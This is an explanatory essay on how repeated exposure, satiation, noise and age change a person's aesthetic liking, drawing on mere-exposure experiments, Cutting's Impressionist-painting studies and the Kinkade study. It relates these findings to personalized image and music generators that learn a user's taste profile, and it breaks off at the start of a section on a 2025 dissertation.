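# How Exposure, Learning and Age Change Individual Aesthetic Taste, and What This Means for Personalized Creative Models

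## What is a change in taste, and how is it told apart from inconsistent answers?

Aesthetic taste is the pattern in a person's likes and dislikes, for example in pictures, songs, dishes and books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics* dates the first thorough attempt to study such responses by experiment to 1876, when Gustav Fechner published *Vorschule der Aesthetik*. Much of the research since then concerns what people like on average. One person's taste is harder to determine, partly because it changes. People tire of songs, learn to enjoy coffee, and come to dislike the posters they had as students. These changes matter more now that companies sell image and music generators that learn an individual customer's taste, because the generators have to rely on the customer's past answers.

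Suppose a woman rates a landscape print 6 out of 7, and a year later rates the same print 4. Her taste may have changed, but several other things could also explain the different ratings.

She may never have had an exact number in mind. On another day she might rate the same vague liking a 5 or a 4, perhaps because she had just looked at something better or was in a bad mood. This is retest noise, which is variation between a person's answers on two occasions that reflects no change in taste. *Stability and Variability in Aesthetic Experience* (2017), a review of the psychology, describes a model of musical liking in which the listener's verdict on a piece depends on mood, attention and social attitudes as well as taste, so the verdict can change even when taste does not.

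Or she may be sick of the print because it has hung over her desk all year. This is satiation, a fall in liking after too much of the same thing, and her liking may recover after a break. Repetition often raises liking before lowering it, a pattern called the inverted-U curve. The last possibility is drift, a lasting change in what she prefers. Perhaps she now likes simpler pictures and will still like them next year.

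It takes more than two ratings to tell which of these happened, because each explanation predicts different later ratings. If the 4 was due to noise or a bad mood, her next few ratings should move back towards 6. If it was due to satiation, her rating should rise again after six months without seeing the print. If her taste drifted, the low rating should persist, and she would probably also rate other landscapes in the same style lower than before.

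A real shift in liking can be too short-lived to count as drift. In a 2010 experiment by Park, Shimojo and Shimojo, young adults who saw some images repeatedly came to prefer familiar faces but new natural scenes. A week later, their preferences had returned to what they were before.

### Liking a work, judging it good, choosing it

The woman might also have answered a different question the second time. She can like the print less and still think it is as good as before, just as people enjoy songs they don't think are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) sets out Immanuel Kant's version of this distinction. For Kant, someone who calls a thing beautiful thinks that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, while someone who enjoys Canary wine makes no claim about other people's taste.

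Ratings of beauty, pleasure and liking are so closely related that telling them apart is "close to impossible", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ratings of artistic quality are easier to distinguish from liking. *Is this a “Fettecke” or just a “greasy corner”?* reports an experiment in which people without art training rated images of art and non-art objects on several 7-point scales. Artistic quality correlated with preference at 0.51 and with originality at 0.87, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Participants tended to prefer the objects they rated higher in artistic quality, but there were many exceptions.

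It is less clear what people mean when they rate quality. *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* suggests that they are guessing what others will like, which would make a quality rating no more objective than a liking rating. Either way, a researcher who asks about liking one year and quality the next can mistake the difference between the questions for a change in taste. An art history course could also make someone's taste seem to change by teaching them what to admire, even if what they like stays the same.

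People can choose something for reasons other than liking it. A person picks a film because the children are in the room, or clicks on a video out of boredom and regrets it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models this problem mathematically, so it shows what can happen under certain assumptions, not how often it happens. The users in the model have inconsistent preferences, and the platform tries to make them happy but sees only their behavior. Users can then spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. Some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy. A record of choices is therefore weaker evidence of what a person likes than it appears to be.

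### How a creative model learns one person's taste

A personalized creative model generates images, music or text and adapts its output to one person's recorded preferences. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, built one for images. The user repeatedly chooses between two images made from the same text prompt. A scoring network shared by all users gives each image 50 scores, which condense some 500 visual attributes such as palette, composition and mood. The user's taste profile is a list of 50 weights, one for each score. An image's predicted appeal to that user, r, is the sum of its 50 scores, each multiplied by its weight. The predicted probability that the user prefers image A to image B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50% when both have equal appeal and moves further from 50% as the gap grows. Fitting the profile means finding the weights that make the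 user's actual choices most probable. The image generator, which turns random noise into a picture, is unchanged. The program instead adjusts the starting noise in small steps, each of which raises the predicted appeal of the result.

A recommender may keep much the same sort of profile as a creative model, but it can only select from existing works. A creative model makes a new work to fit the profile, so any error in the profile affects the work itself.

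The formula allows for inconsistency, since a user can sometimes pick the less appealing image, but it does not account for changes in taste. Every past choice counts equally, whatever its date, so a user whose taste changed halfway through the record would get a profile somewhere between the old taste and the new one.

For 631 real users, Bai and colleagues correctly predicted about 77% of the choices held out of the fitting, compared with roughly 70% when they used a single set of weights for everybody. The personal part of the profile clearly helps predict choices. The evidence that it produces better pictures is weaker. The personalized images beat the ordinary ones in 63% of comparisons, but a language model judged them from each user's recorded preferences, and the users never saw the images.

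Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, used ratings instead. About 200 people scored some 5,000 AI-generated images on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", which produced 70,000 ratings. The researchers asked for aesthetic quality but treat the answers as a measure of liking. They then had real viewers choose between finished images. Images tuned to the viewer's own profile scored 1065, those tuned to somebody else's scored 1038, and untuned images scored 1016. The advantage of the viewer's own profile over somebody else's is real but small. If the scores follow the usual chess-rating convention, viewers would pick the image tuned to them over one tuned to somebody else about 54 times in 100.

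Noise limits how well any such model can do, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that the user would not repeat. Engineers first met this problem in recommender systems, and Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, measured it by having people rate the same movies more than once. Maerten and colleagues approached it indirectly. Their model ordered two images correctly 66% of the time for new users, and nearly 80% of the time once they discarded pairs with similar ratings, which they take to be largely noise. Some of those pairs surely are, but pairs with very different ratings are easier to order in any case, so the improvement does not measure the amount of noise the way repeat ratings would.

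Commercial systems use the same kind of record. Suno, a music generator, introduced a feature called My Taste in March 2026, and the company's announcement, *Introducing v5.5* (2026), describes it as learning a user's usual genres, moods and references over time. The image company Midjourney tells users in *Profiles and Moodboards* that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be "fairly stable by 200". Stable here means that further ratings no longer change the profile much, not that the user's taste will stay the same. Midjourney also later changed how it collects ratings. *Personalization and Web Updates* describes an interface in which users click through a list of images instead of comparing two at a time. A profile could shift after a change like that even if the person's taste had not changed.

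### Two rankings, two weeks apart

In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) tested how consistently 76 people aged 3 to 99 judged the same pictures twice. Each person received four sets of eight printed images: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters. They arranged each set from least to most favorite, then did it again two weeks later without having known that they would.

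The researchers calculated a stability index by counting how many places each image had moved, averaging this over the eight images, and subtracting the average from 4. An identical order scores 4 and a complete reversal scores 0. They simulated pairs of random orders 100,000 times, and these scored 1.37 on average.

| Group | People | Stability index | Average places moved per image |
|---|---|---|---|
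| Ages 3–6 | 13 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Ages 7–9 | 9 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Ages 11–16 | 11 | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| Undergraduates, 20–22 | 16 | 2.93 | 1.07 |
| Adults, 30 and over | 12 | 2.79 | 1.21 |
| Elderly, average age 74 | 15 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Random orders | – | 1.37 | 2.63 |

Every group was more consistent than chance, so even the small children had some preferences that lasted two weeks. The youngest and oldest groups were the least consistent, which goes against the popular idea that people become set in their ways as they age. Consistency hardly differed among the groups between age 7 and middle adulthood.

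Pugach and colleagues may overstate the case when they conclude that human taste is rather unstable at every age. A ranking does not allow ties, so two pictures that someone likes equally must take different places, and their order can be nearly random. If each picture in a set of eight swapped places with its neighbor, the index would be 3.0, slightly above the undergraduates' score. Two weeks is also a short time for taste to change. Much of the movement in the table is probably noise or mood, but two sessions are too few to separate these from real change.

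The age pattern needs caution as well. The groups have 9 to 16 people each, and age accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the scores. The design is cross-sectional, meaning that it compares different people of different ages and follows nobody as they grow older. The elderly participants came from an earlier study in Vienna, while everyone else lived in or around Geneva, New York. Their lower score might reflect age, or upbringing, or something about how that group took to the task. (How musical taste changes over a lifetime is a different matter again, since a person can be very consistent from week to week and still end up somewhere new after thirty years.)

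Memory is another complication, because someone who remembers an earlier ranking can reproduce it. The youngest and oldest groups recognized about 76% of the images they had seen before, against 94% or more in the other groups. But memory is unlikely to be the full explanation, because earlier studies found that people with dementia ranked pictures about as consistently as healthy people of their age. Pugach and colleagues favor cognitive control, the ability to adapt one's thinking to the situation, which also peaks in early adulthood, but they did not measure it in their participants.

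### Separating noise from drift

Repeating the test at more than one interval can distinguish a change in taste from inconsistent answers. In an invented example, a man rates 100 pictures today, tomorrow and in two years. Today's ratings correlate at 0.8 with tomorrow's and at 0.5 with those made in two years.

His taste will hardly have changed overnight, so the shortfall from 1 to 0.8 is noise. Noise alone would also give a correlation of about 0.8 after two years, because his answers would be no noisier then than tomorrow. The two-year correlation is 0.5, so noise alone cannot explain it. Noise lowers both correlations by about the same factor, so dividing 0.5 by 0.8 cancels that factor and gives roughly 0.63. This estimates his true stability, meaning how closely his underlying likings on the two dates agree.

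If he remembers his ratings from the day before and repeats them, the 0.8 is too high, and dividing by it makes his taste look less stable than it is. A correlation also does not detect a change that affects all the pictures equally, so his taste would look perfectly stable even if he now rated every picture lower by the same amount.

The 0.63 does not prove drift either, because satiation or a passing mood could also lower the later correlation. A retest after a month would help distinguish these causes. If the correlation has already dropped to about 0.5 by then and stays there for two years, passing states are the more likely cause. A gradual decline over the two years would suggest drift.

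The closest real figures, both cited by Pugach and colleagues, are a retest correlation of 0.74 after one week, for university students rating the attractiveness of faces, and one of about 0.6 to 0.7 after five months, for nine adults judging geometric shapes. Because the people and pictures were different, the gap could just as well reflect the difference between faces and shapes as a decline over time.

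## What does repeated exposure do to liking, and why?

People can come to like something more simply by encountering it repeatedly, without reward or explanation. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect. The idea was already old, but most of the direct evidence had come from classrooms where teachers played records to their own students, who often called out their opinions in front of each other.

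Everyday evidence that people like familiar things more is plentiful but ambiguous, as Zajonc showed in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). He asked high-school students in the American Midwest to rate vegetables. For the seven with farm production figures, the order of liking almost matched the order of tonnage, with a correlation of 0.96. Students may have liked corn because they encountered it often, or farmers may have grown so much of it because people liked it. Only an experiment that controls the number of encounters can separate these explanations.

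### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc ran three such experiments with nearly identical designs. In the experiment with words, 72 people came in one at a time, supposedly to practice pronouncing a foreign language. Each person saw words on 86 cards, for about two seconds per card. Two words appeared once, two appeared twice, and other pairs appeared 5, 10 and 25 times, in random order. Afterwards each person rated these ten words and two new ones on a 7-point scale. Zajonc rotated the words between people, so that the word one person saw 25 times was new to someone else, and the result could not be due to some words simply sounding nicer.

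| Material | Task during exposure | Question afterwards | Items rated higher after 5–25 exposures than after 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 supposed Turkish adjectives | Read them aloud | Does it mean something good or bad? | 12 of 12 |
| 12 Chinese-like characters | Look at them | Does it mean something good or bad? | 11 of 12 |
| 12 yearbook photographs of men | Look at them | How much might you like this man? | 9 of 12 |

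The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 2 raised them about as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures should add little to how much someone likes a word they have already read a thousand times. If the same holds for art, repetition should matter most for unfamiliar work and very little for old favorites.

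In two of the three experiments, people guessed whether a word or character meant something good, not whether they liked it. A person can guess "good" without enjoying how the word or character looks. The experiment with photographs came closer to measuring aesthetic liking, although liking a stranger's face is still different from liking a picture.

### Liking without recognition

People might prefer repeated things because they recognize them. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) tested this in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* by trying to prevent recognition. They showed 24 people ten irregular black octagons, five times each, for one millisecond in dim light, so the viewers could make out little more than a flash. The viewers then saw ten pairs of octagons, each pair for one second, with one old and one new octagon in each. They said which they liked better and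 which they had seen before.

Participants picked the octagon they had seen before as the familiar one 48% of the time, no better than chance, but they liked it better 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 preferred the old shapes overall, and only five recognized them at better than chance. Participants also seem to have felt this preference. They chose the old shape 48% of the time when they said they were only guessing which one they liked, and about 60% of the time when they were sure or half-sure.

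This result is striking, but the experiment was small. With 240 judgments, a score of 48% is compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 54%, so some faint recognition may have survived. Attempts to replicate the result have been mixed. Fox and Burns ran three experiments in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold* and found no rise in liking for things that people did not recognize. Several later studies also found small effects or none when people were unaware of the exposures. There is much more evidence for the ordinary effect, in which people can plainly see what they are shown.

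### How large is the effect?

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled the results of 208 experiments and found an average correlation of r = 0.26 between exposure and liking. Squaring r gives about 0.07, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from everything else, including what the thing looked like and who was judging it.

With an effect of 0.26 and two groups of equal size, a randomly chosen rating of an often-seen item would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a rarely seen item about 65 times in 100. If exposure had no effect, this would happen 50 times in 100.

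Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, showed 100 American adults Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. On a scale from −3 (dislike) to 3 (like), items that people had never seen averaged −0.28 and items they had seen nine times averaged 0.30. Repeated exposure raised the average only from slightly below neutral to slightly above it.

The published average may also be somewhat too high. In *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, Kirby (2014) lists several failures to find the effect and suspects that others were never published. More recently, Chow and colleagues ran four similar experiments with faces, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults, and found no effect in either age group, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. These four failures don't outweigh the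 208 experiments, but they suggest that the effect depends on conditions that researchers don't fully understand.

### When does liking start to fall?

An average effect hides the shape of the change. If liking rises for 20 exposures and then falls for 20, comparing the beginning with the end may show nothing. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, therefore fitted curves instead, 268 of them from 81 articles. A curve of this kind has the form

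liking = a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of exposures, a is the liking at the start, b sets the initial rise and c sets how strongly the curve bends down. While n is small, the bn term dominates and liking rises. The n² term grows faster and eventually wins. The peak comes at n = b/(2c). Montoya and colleagues found a positive b and a downward bend, which together make an inverted-U curve.

Typical experiments may stop well before liking peaks. Mrkva and Van Boven cite the same meta-analysis as showing that liking rises until about 60 exposures in designs like theirs, but Zajonc stopped at 25 and they stopped at 27. An experimenter who stops that early could easily conclude that liking only goes up.

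The inverted U appeared for all kinds of visual material but not for sounds. People may still tire of a song, because a pooled analysis can miss a peak if the experiments with sound used too few repetitions or if liking peaked at very different points across them. Experiments with repeated listening and James Cutting's studies of Impressionist paintings address more directly whether real music and pictures follow the same curve.

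The inverted U appeared when each exposure lasted less than 10 seconds or more than a minute, but not in between. It is hard to see why intermediate exposures would prevent boredom when shorter and longer ones do not. The experiments with different durations probably differed in other ways, so this pattern may have little to do with exposure length.

The timing of the ratings also mattered. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U when people rated the items only after seeing all of them. People who rate an item after every showing may remember their last answer and repeat it, which would flatten the curve, although the meta-analysis does not establish that this is the reason. Measuring taste repeatedly may therefore produce a different curve from measuring it once.

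### Growing less wary of the new

In Zajonc's own explanation, animals benefit from fearing new things, which might be dangerous. If nothing bad happens, the fear weakens with each encounter and the animal's attitude improves. He cites Konrad Lorenz's description of a young raven that flies up to a perch when it sees an unfamiliar object, stares at it for hours, and only then comes closer. The absence of harm is enough to improve the animal's attitude without any reward, and Zajonc's later review, *Mere Exposure*, treats that absence as a form of conditioning.

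If this is right, new things should put the body on alert and familiar things should not. Zajonc tested this by showing 15 people the nonsense words and measuring their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Their responses shrank as the words were repeated and leveled off after seven or eight exposures. A word that first appeared on the 67th trial still produced a large response, so the decline was not simply due to people settling down as the session went on.

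That fits the account well, but skin conductance measures arousal of any kind, so people could have been interested in the new words rather than afraid of them. The response also stopped falling after about eight exposures, whereas a logarithmic rise in ratings would continue up to 25, so something besides fading alarm would have to produce the later part of the rise.

People's own reports give the account only modest support. In Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment, average uneasiness about an item fell from 2.00 for new items to 1.77 after nine exposures, on a scale from 1 to 5. People were barely uneasy to begin with, as one would expect with a fragment of an abstract painting. In a later experiment, liking rose with exposure but uneasiness did not change reliably. Wariness may matter more for a strange food or a jarring piece of music than for the bland material used in most experiments.

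Nor does fading wariness explain why liking should ever fall. At best, fear drops to zero and liking stays where it is.

### Habituation and tedium

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity and art, proposed around 1970 that repeated exposure to something starts two processes at once. Habituation makes the thing less unsettling and raises liking, quickly at first and then more slowly. Boredom lowers liking and keeps building. The liking a person reports is the gain from habituation minus the loss from boredom.

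The numbers below are invented to show how habituation and tedium together produce a peak in liking. Habituation can add at most 4 points, and every five exposures add half of the remainder. Tedium subtracts 0.08 points per exposure.

| Exposures | Gain from habituation | Loss from tedium | Change in liking | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 | ████████████████ |
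| 10 | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.2 | ██████████████████████ |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.2 | +2.3 | ███████████████████████ |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.6 | +2.2 | ██████████████████████ |
| 30 | 3.9 | 2.4 | +1.5 | ███████████████ |
| 40 | 4.0 | 3.2 | +0.8 | ████████ |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | |

The peak in liking comes from the two processes combined, since neither peaks on its own. Liking rises as long as the next exposure adds more habituation than tedium, which here is until about the 14th exposure. After that, each exposure adds more tedium than habituation, and liking falls. By the 50th, the person likes the thing no better than at the start, but now because it is boring rather than strange.

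The distinction matters for recovery from satiation. Suppose a person stops at 40 exposures, and a few months away remove all the tedium but none of the habituation. With the invented numbers, liking would rise from +0.8 to +4.0, well above the earlier peak. A real break would probably restore less liking, because the benefits of familiarity can also fade. In the experiment by Park, Shimojo and Shimojo, people's preferences had returned to where they started after just one week.

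Berlyne's account predicts that liking follows an inverted U as exposure increases, and Montoya and colleagues found this pattern for pictures. The account also predicts that people get bored sooner when one item is shown repeatedly on its own than when it is mixed with others. Consistent with this, Bornstein's meta-analysis found a moderate exposure effect when several items shared a presentation and no significant effect when each item had its own.

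The missing peak for sounds is harder to reconcile with Berlyne's account, which gives no reason why people wouldn't get bored of sounds. The missing peak for exposures of between 10 seconds and a minute poses the same problem. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model, including Berlyne's, adequately explains the findings. The account is also a little too flexible, because unless a researcher measures habituation and tedium separately, some combination of the two will fit almost any curve.

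### Ease, and mistaking it for liking

Processing fluency is the ease with which the mind takes in a stimulus. Repetition increases it, so a face or pattern takes less effort to process the tenth time than the first. Psychologists disagree about how that ease leads to liking.

On the simpler view, people enjoy things a bit more when they are easy to take in, because ease is itself pleasant. If so, making something easier to see should raise liking even without repetition, and it did in earlier experiments that varied the contrast between a figure and its background.

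Bornstein and D'Agostino proposed a less direct explanation, misattribution. In their account, people who have seen a pattern several times and forgotten it find it easy to process when they see it again, but don't know why. When asked how much they like it, they take that ease as a sign of liking. If they remembered seeing the pattern before, they would attribute the ease to that and discount it. The account therefore predicts that exposure should increase liking most in people who don't remember it.

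Some of the evidence supports this account. Bornstein's meta-analysis found weaker effects when people could recognize the items well, and he and D'Agostino later found that 5-millisecond glimpses raised liking more than half-second views. The octagon results also fit. But findings in this part of the literature have been hard to replicate, and Fox and Burns's three failed attempts to replicate them are direct evidence against the account.

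*An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect* (Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia, 2007) tested the two versions with banner advertisements that people saw in passing. Repetition raised liking, as usual. The results ruled out misattribution and favored the explanation that ease of processing immediately feels pleasant.

Even the simpler version does not easily explain two findings. Kirby mentions a 2000 experiment by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in which repeated exposure also raised liking for things people had never seen, including some that looked quite different. It is not obvious why new, dissimilar things should be easier to take in, and a general improvement in mood would explain the result better. Repetition also does much less for things people dislike from the start, although liking should rise for any material if ease is always pleasant.

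### Does thinking about it help?

The misattribution account predicts that better memory of the exposures will weaken their effect on liking. In six experiments at the University of Washington, Kirby had people keep some items actively in mind and found that this strengthened the effect.

In the preliminary experiment, 85 students watched letters appear one at a time. They had to remember four of the letters throughout and press the space bar whenever one of those appeared. Four other letters appeared just as often, but the students did not have to remember them. A test of how quickly the students paired letters with pleasant or unpleasant words then showed that they strongly preferred the letters they had kept in mind.

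Pressing a key for a letter might itself make people like that letter more, so in the next experiment half of the 367 students pressed the key for the other letters instead. The preference was just as strong. The result was the same with abstract images, which nobody can silently repeat as words.

The last two experiments added items that the students had never seen. Letter strings alternated with abstract images, and each student had to judge, for only one of the two types, whether each item matched the previous one of that type. This forced them to hold each item in mind until the next one of its type appeared. Students liked these rehearsed items more than the items they had only seen, and they liked the new items least.

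Kirby pooled the self-reported ratings and expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings usually spread:

| Comparison | Difference in liking |
|---|---|
| Rehearsed items over items merely seen | 0.44 |
| Rehearsed items over new items | 0.54 |
| Items merely seen over new items | 0.25 |

Merely seeing an item therefore raised liking a bit less than half as much as seeing and rehearsing it. Students also remembered the rehearsed items as appearing more often, about 19 times versus 16 for the items they only saw, although both had appeared equally often. Under the misattribution account, people this aware of past exposures should discount them and show a smaller effect. Kirby acknowledges that the account could still hold for glimpses too brief to remember.

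The effect could also have causes other than rehearsal. The task made the rehearsed items important, and spotting a match may feel like a small success. In the last two experiments, the order of the tests affected the results so much that the main analysis kept only the students who gave their ratings first. The advantage of rehearsal appears across several tasks, but 0.44 is probably not a reliable figure for other settings.

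The result also affects how we should interpret Zajonc's experiments. He had people pronounce the words, told those who saw the characters that they were learning a language, and presented the photograph experiment as a study of visual memory. Kirby points out that all this would encourage people to rehearse. Participants may therefore have done more than merely see the material, and a picture that someone studies should gain more liking than one that hangs unnoticed in a corridor.

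### Standing out from the rest

Mrkva and Van Boven propose that repetition increases liking largely by making an item salient, meaning that it stands out from its surroundings. In the usual experiment, items shown nine times appear among items shown once or three times, so they have both a high total number of exposures and more exposures than their neighbors. In wariness and fluency theories, the effect depends on the total. If it depends on salience, the number of exposures relative to neighboring items should matter more.

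They first looked at old experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters exactly nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 where the other characters appeared three times, 0.20 where others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 where others appeared 243 times. The experiments differed in other respects, so the results only hinted that liking for a character depends on how often people see the others.

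They then tested the idea on 400 people and found that repetition raised liking more than twice as much when some items appeared more often than others. Among people who saw a mixture of items shown once, three times or nine times, average liking rose from −0.04 for items shown once to 0.48 for items shown nine times, a difference of 0.52. Among people whose items all appeared equally often, liking averaged 0.36 for those who saw every item once and 0.58 for those who saw every item nine times, a difference of 0.22.

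In a further experiment, 192 people watched slideshows in which some items appeared nine times. For half of the participants, the other items appeared one or three times, so nine was the highest count. For the rest, the other items appeared 18 or 27 times, so nine was the lowest. Liking rose with an item's exposure rank within its slideshow, and once the researchers took rank into account, the total number of exposures made no detectable difference.

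This experiment also compared pleasant and unpleasant material. Average liking for words with positive meanings rose from 0.67 for the least frequent to 0.96 for the most frequent, but for negative words it hardly changed, from −0.60 to −0.57. Salience could explain the difference, because people react more strongly to things that stand out. A stronger reaction to a pleasant word would add to a general rise in liking, while a stronger reaction to an unpleasant word would cancel it out. On this view, a person who already dislikes a style would not like it much more after seeing more of it.

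Salience can also raise liking without extra exposures. In their last experiment, Mrkva and Van Boven showed nine words or characters together for equal lengths of time, with one printed in a different shade of gray. People liked that one better. This may help explain Kirby's results too, since an item someone is trying to remember will stand out from the ones that don't matter.

The evidence has weak points. When people had to search for a target image during the slideshow, repetition did not significantly raise liking, although being the target did. Much of the evidence for salience over fluency comes from people's ratings of how much an item stood out, and people may say an item stood out because they liked it. Mrkva and Van Boven concede that ease also depends on comparison, since a pattern feels easy partly because its neighbors feel hard. Salience and fluency could both contribute to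 liking.

The accounts make different predictions when a person sees almost nothing but one style, which can easily happen with an image generator that has settled on a taste profile. If familiarity increases liking by making the style easier to process or by reducing suspicion of it, liking should keep rising until boredom sets in. If familiarity works by making the style stand out from others, repetition should add much less, because the person sees few other styles to contrast it with.

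## Does exposure work for real art and music, and does it carry over to new works?

Most experiments on mere exposure use material such as nonsense words and irregular octagons rather than art. In 2003 James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, published six studies that tested the idea on French Impressionist paintings. He argued that famous paintings stay famous partly because people keep seeing them, in books and museums and on posters, calendars and towels, and come to like them.

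### Counting paintings in library books

Cutting used 66 pictures from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought the work of Monet, Renoir, Degas and other friends when few people wanted it. Caillebotte left the collection to the French state, which accepted only about half of it. Cutting paired each picture with another by the same artist, in the same general style, from about the same years and with the same kind of subject, for a total of 132 images.

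He could not know how often a student had seen each picture, so he used the number of times it was reproduced in books as a proxy. Over 20 months, he and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 images in 980 books. The median was 16 reproductions per image, but Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times and five of the pictures appeared only twice.

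Students then saw each pair side by side for about eight seconds and chose the picture they liked more. They chose the one that had been reproduced more often 59% of the time. The preference was stronger when the gap in reproductions was larger, with a correlation of 0.54 between preference and the difference in the logarithms of the two counts. The preference was the same for students who visited museums and students who didn't. Students said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they can't simply have been choosing pictures they already knew they liked.

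| Viewers | Pairs | Chose the more often reproduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| 166 students | 66 | 59% |
| 19 faculty members and graduate students | 25 | 57% |
| 112 students, a later class | 25 | 58% |
| 63 children aged 6 to 9 | 24 | 51% |
| 116 students who had seen the less reproduced pictures more often in class | 51 | 48% |

Cutting tested children partly to check whether students preferred the frequently reproduced paintings because publishers choose better paintings, rather than because of exposure. The children had seen little Impressionist art, and they showed no preference for the frequently reproduced paintings. Their choices weren't random, since the age groups largely agreed with one another and seemed to go for bright colors.

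That result fits Cutting's explanation, but it also fits the objection. A six-year-old may not yet see what makes one Degas better than another, and adults could have gained better judgment along with more exposure. Cutting did rule out two simpler explanations, because students' ratings of how complex the pictures were and how typical of Impressionism did not predict which ones people preferred.

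### Showing the lesser-known works four times as often

In the last study, Cutting controlled the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed his students about a dozen paintings, one at a time, for two seconds each and without comment. Over the term, he showed the less reproduced picture in each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At a later lecture, the students chose between the two pictures in each pair.

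They picked the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the first group of students, who judged the same 51 pairs without having seen these slides. The more reproduced picture was chosen less often than in the first group in 41 of 50 pairs, with one tie.

Showing a painting before a lecture does not change its quality, so quality cannot explain this shift. Cutting did not randomly assign students to the two groups, which were different classes two years apart. But the preferences of different groups in these studies agreed closely (correlations of 0.80 and 0.84 with the first group), so an ordinary difference between classes is unlikely to explain a shift of nine percentage points.

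Cutting went further and proposed that exposure alone explains both the classroom result and the original preference for often reproduced pictures. This does not follow from the classroom study, which shows only that exposure can change preferences. Some of the original 59% could still come from quality, or from something else that both publishers and students respond to.

It is also a little odd that three extra glimpses cancelled whatever advantage years of books and posters had given the better-known pictures. Perhaps recent exposures count for more than old ones, or perhaps the students had hardly seen any of these paintings before, so that even the "frequent" ones were close to new. The second explanation would also fit the similar shifts in preference, which were 9.2 points in the pairs with few reproductions and 9.0 in the pairs with many. If liking rises with the logarithm of exposure,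 as it did in Zajonc's experiments, the extra showings should have mattered most for the rarest pictures.

### Does it work for bad art?

All of Cutting's pictures were by admired painters. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe an experiment they published in 2013 that included less admired work. They showed students paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, a very popular American painter whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics".

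The design followed Cutting's. More than 100 students at Leeds took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*. Midway through their classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings.

Students liked the Kinkade paintings less after seeing them more often. Meskin and colleagues write only that liking for the Millais paintings did not fall in the same way, while Matthew Kieran, one of the four researchers, says in the University of Leeds announcement that students liked them more. The experiment supports only the weaker claim, compatible with all the accounts, that repetition reduced liking for the Kinkade paintings but not for the Millais paintings.

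The researchers conclude that people remain sensitive to quality, and that repeated viewing brings out how bad a bad picture is. They suggest, as a rough test, that a work is probably bad if people like it less the more they see it. But they also mention that they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as bad art in a follow-up, and dropped him because the pictures were growing on them. If researchers choose their bad art this way, repetition will always seem to lower liking for it, because they have removed the cases where liking rose.

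Another possible explanation is that Kinkade's pictures are easy to take in, so viewers have little to get used to and get bored early. On Berlyne's account of habituation and tedium, liking would then peak after one or two showings and fall. The decline would reflect how fast people tire of a picture, which need not match how good it is.

In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, which is mainly a reply to a philosopher's criticism of his work, Cutting also objects that the Kinkade experiment can't be generalized from one bad painter to all bad art. He argues that a proper test would need at least two bad artists and at least two good ones, all from the same period so that differences in style don't affect the comparison. The results would have to be similar within each group and different between the groups. Unlike Cutting, Meskin and colleagues also did not compare pairs of pictures by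 the same artist.

These are fair points, and Cutting readily accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art. He says he never denied that quality matters, but left it out because he has no idea how to measure it. In his fuller account of how a painting becomes and stays famous, mere exposure is one of six causes. Others include early purchases by collectors, a place in a museum, and publicity from art historians. So the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cutting claims that exposure gives a picture some advantage when everything else is equal, and a fall in liking for Kinkade does not refute that.

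### Paintings that repetition did not help

More recent experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that people come to like art just by seeing it. In a Duke University doctoral dissertation, *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) reports several attempts to increase liking for paintings by showing them three times, for three seconds each.

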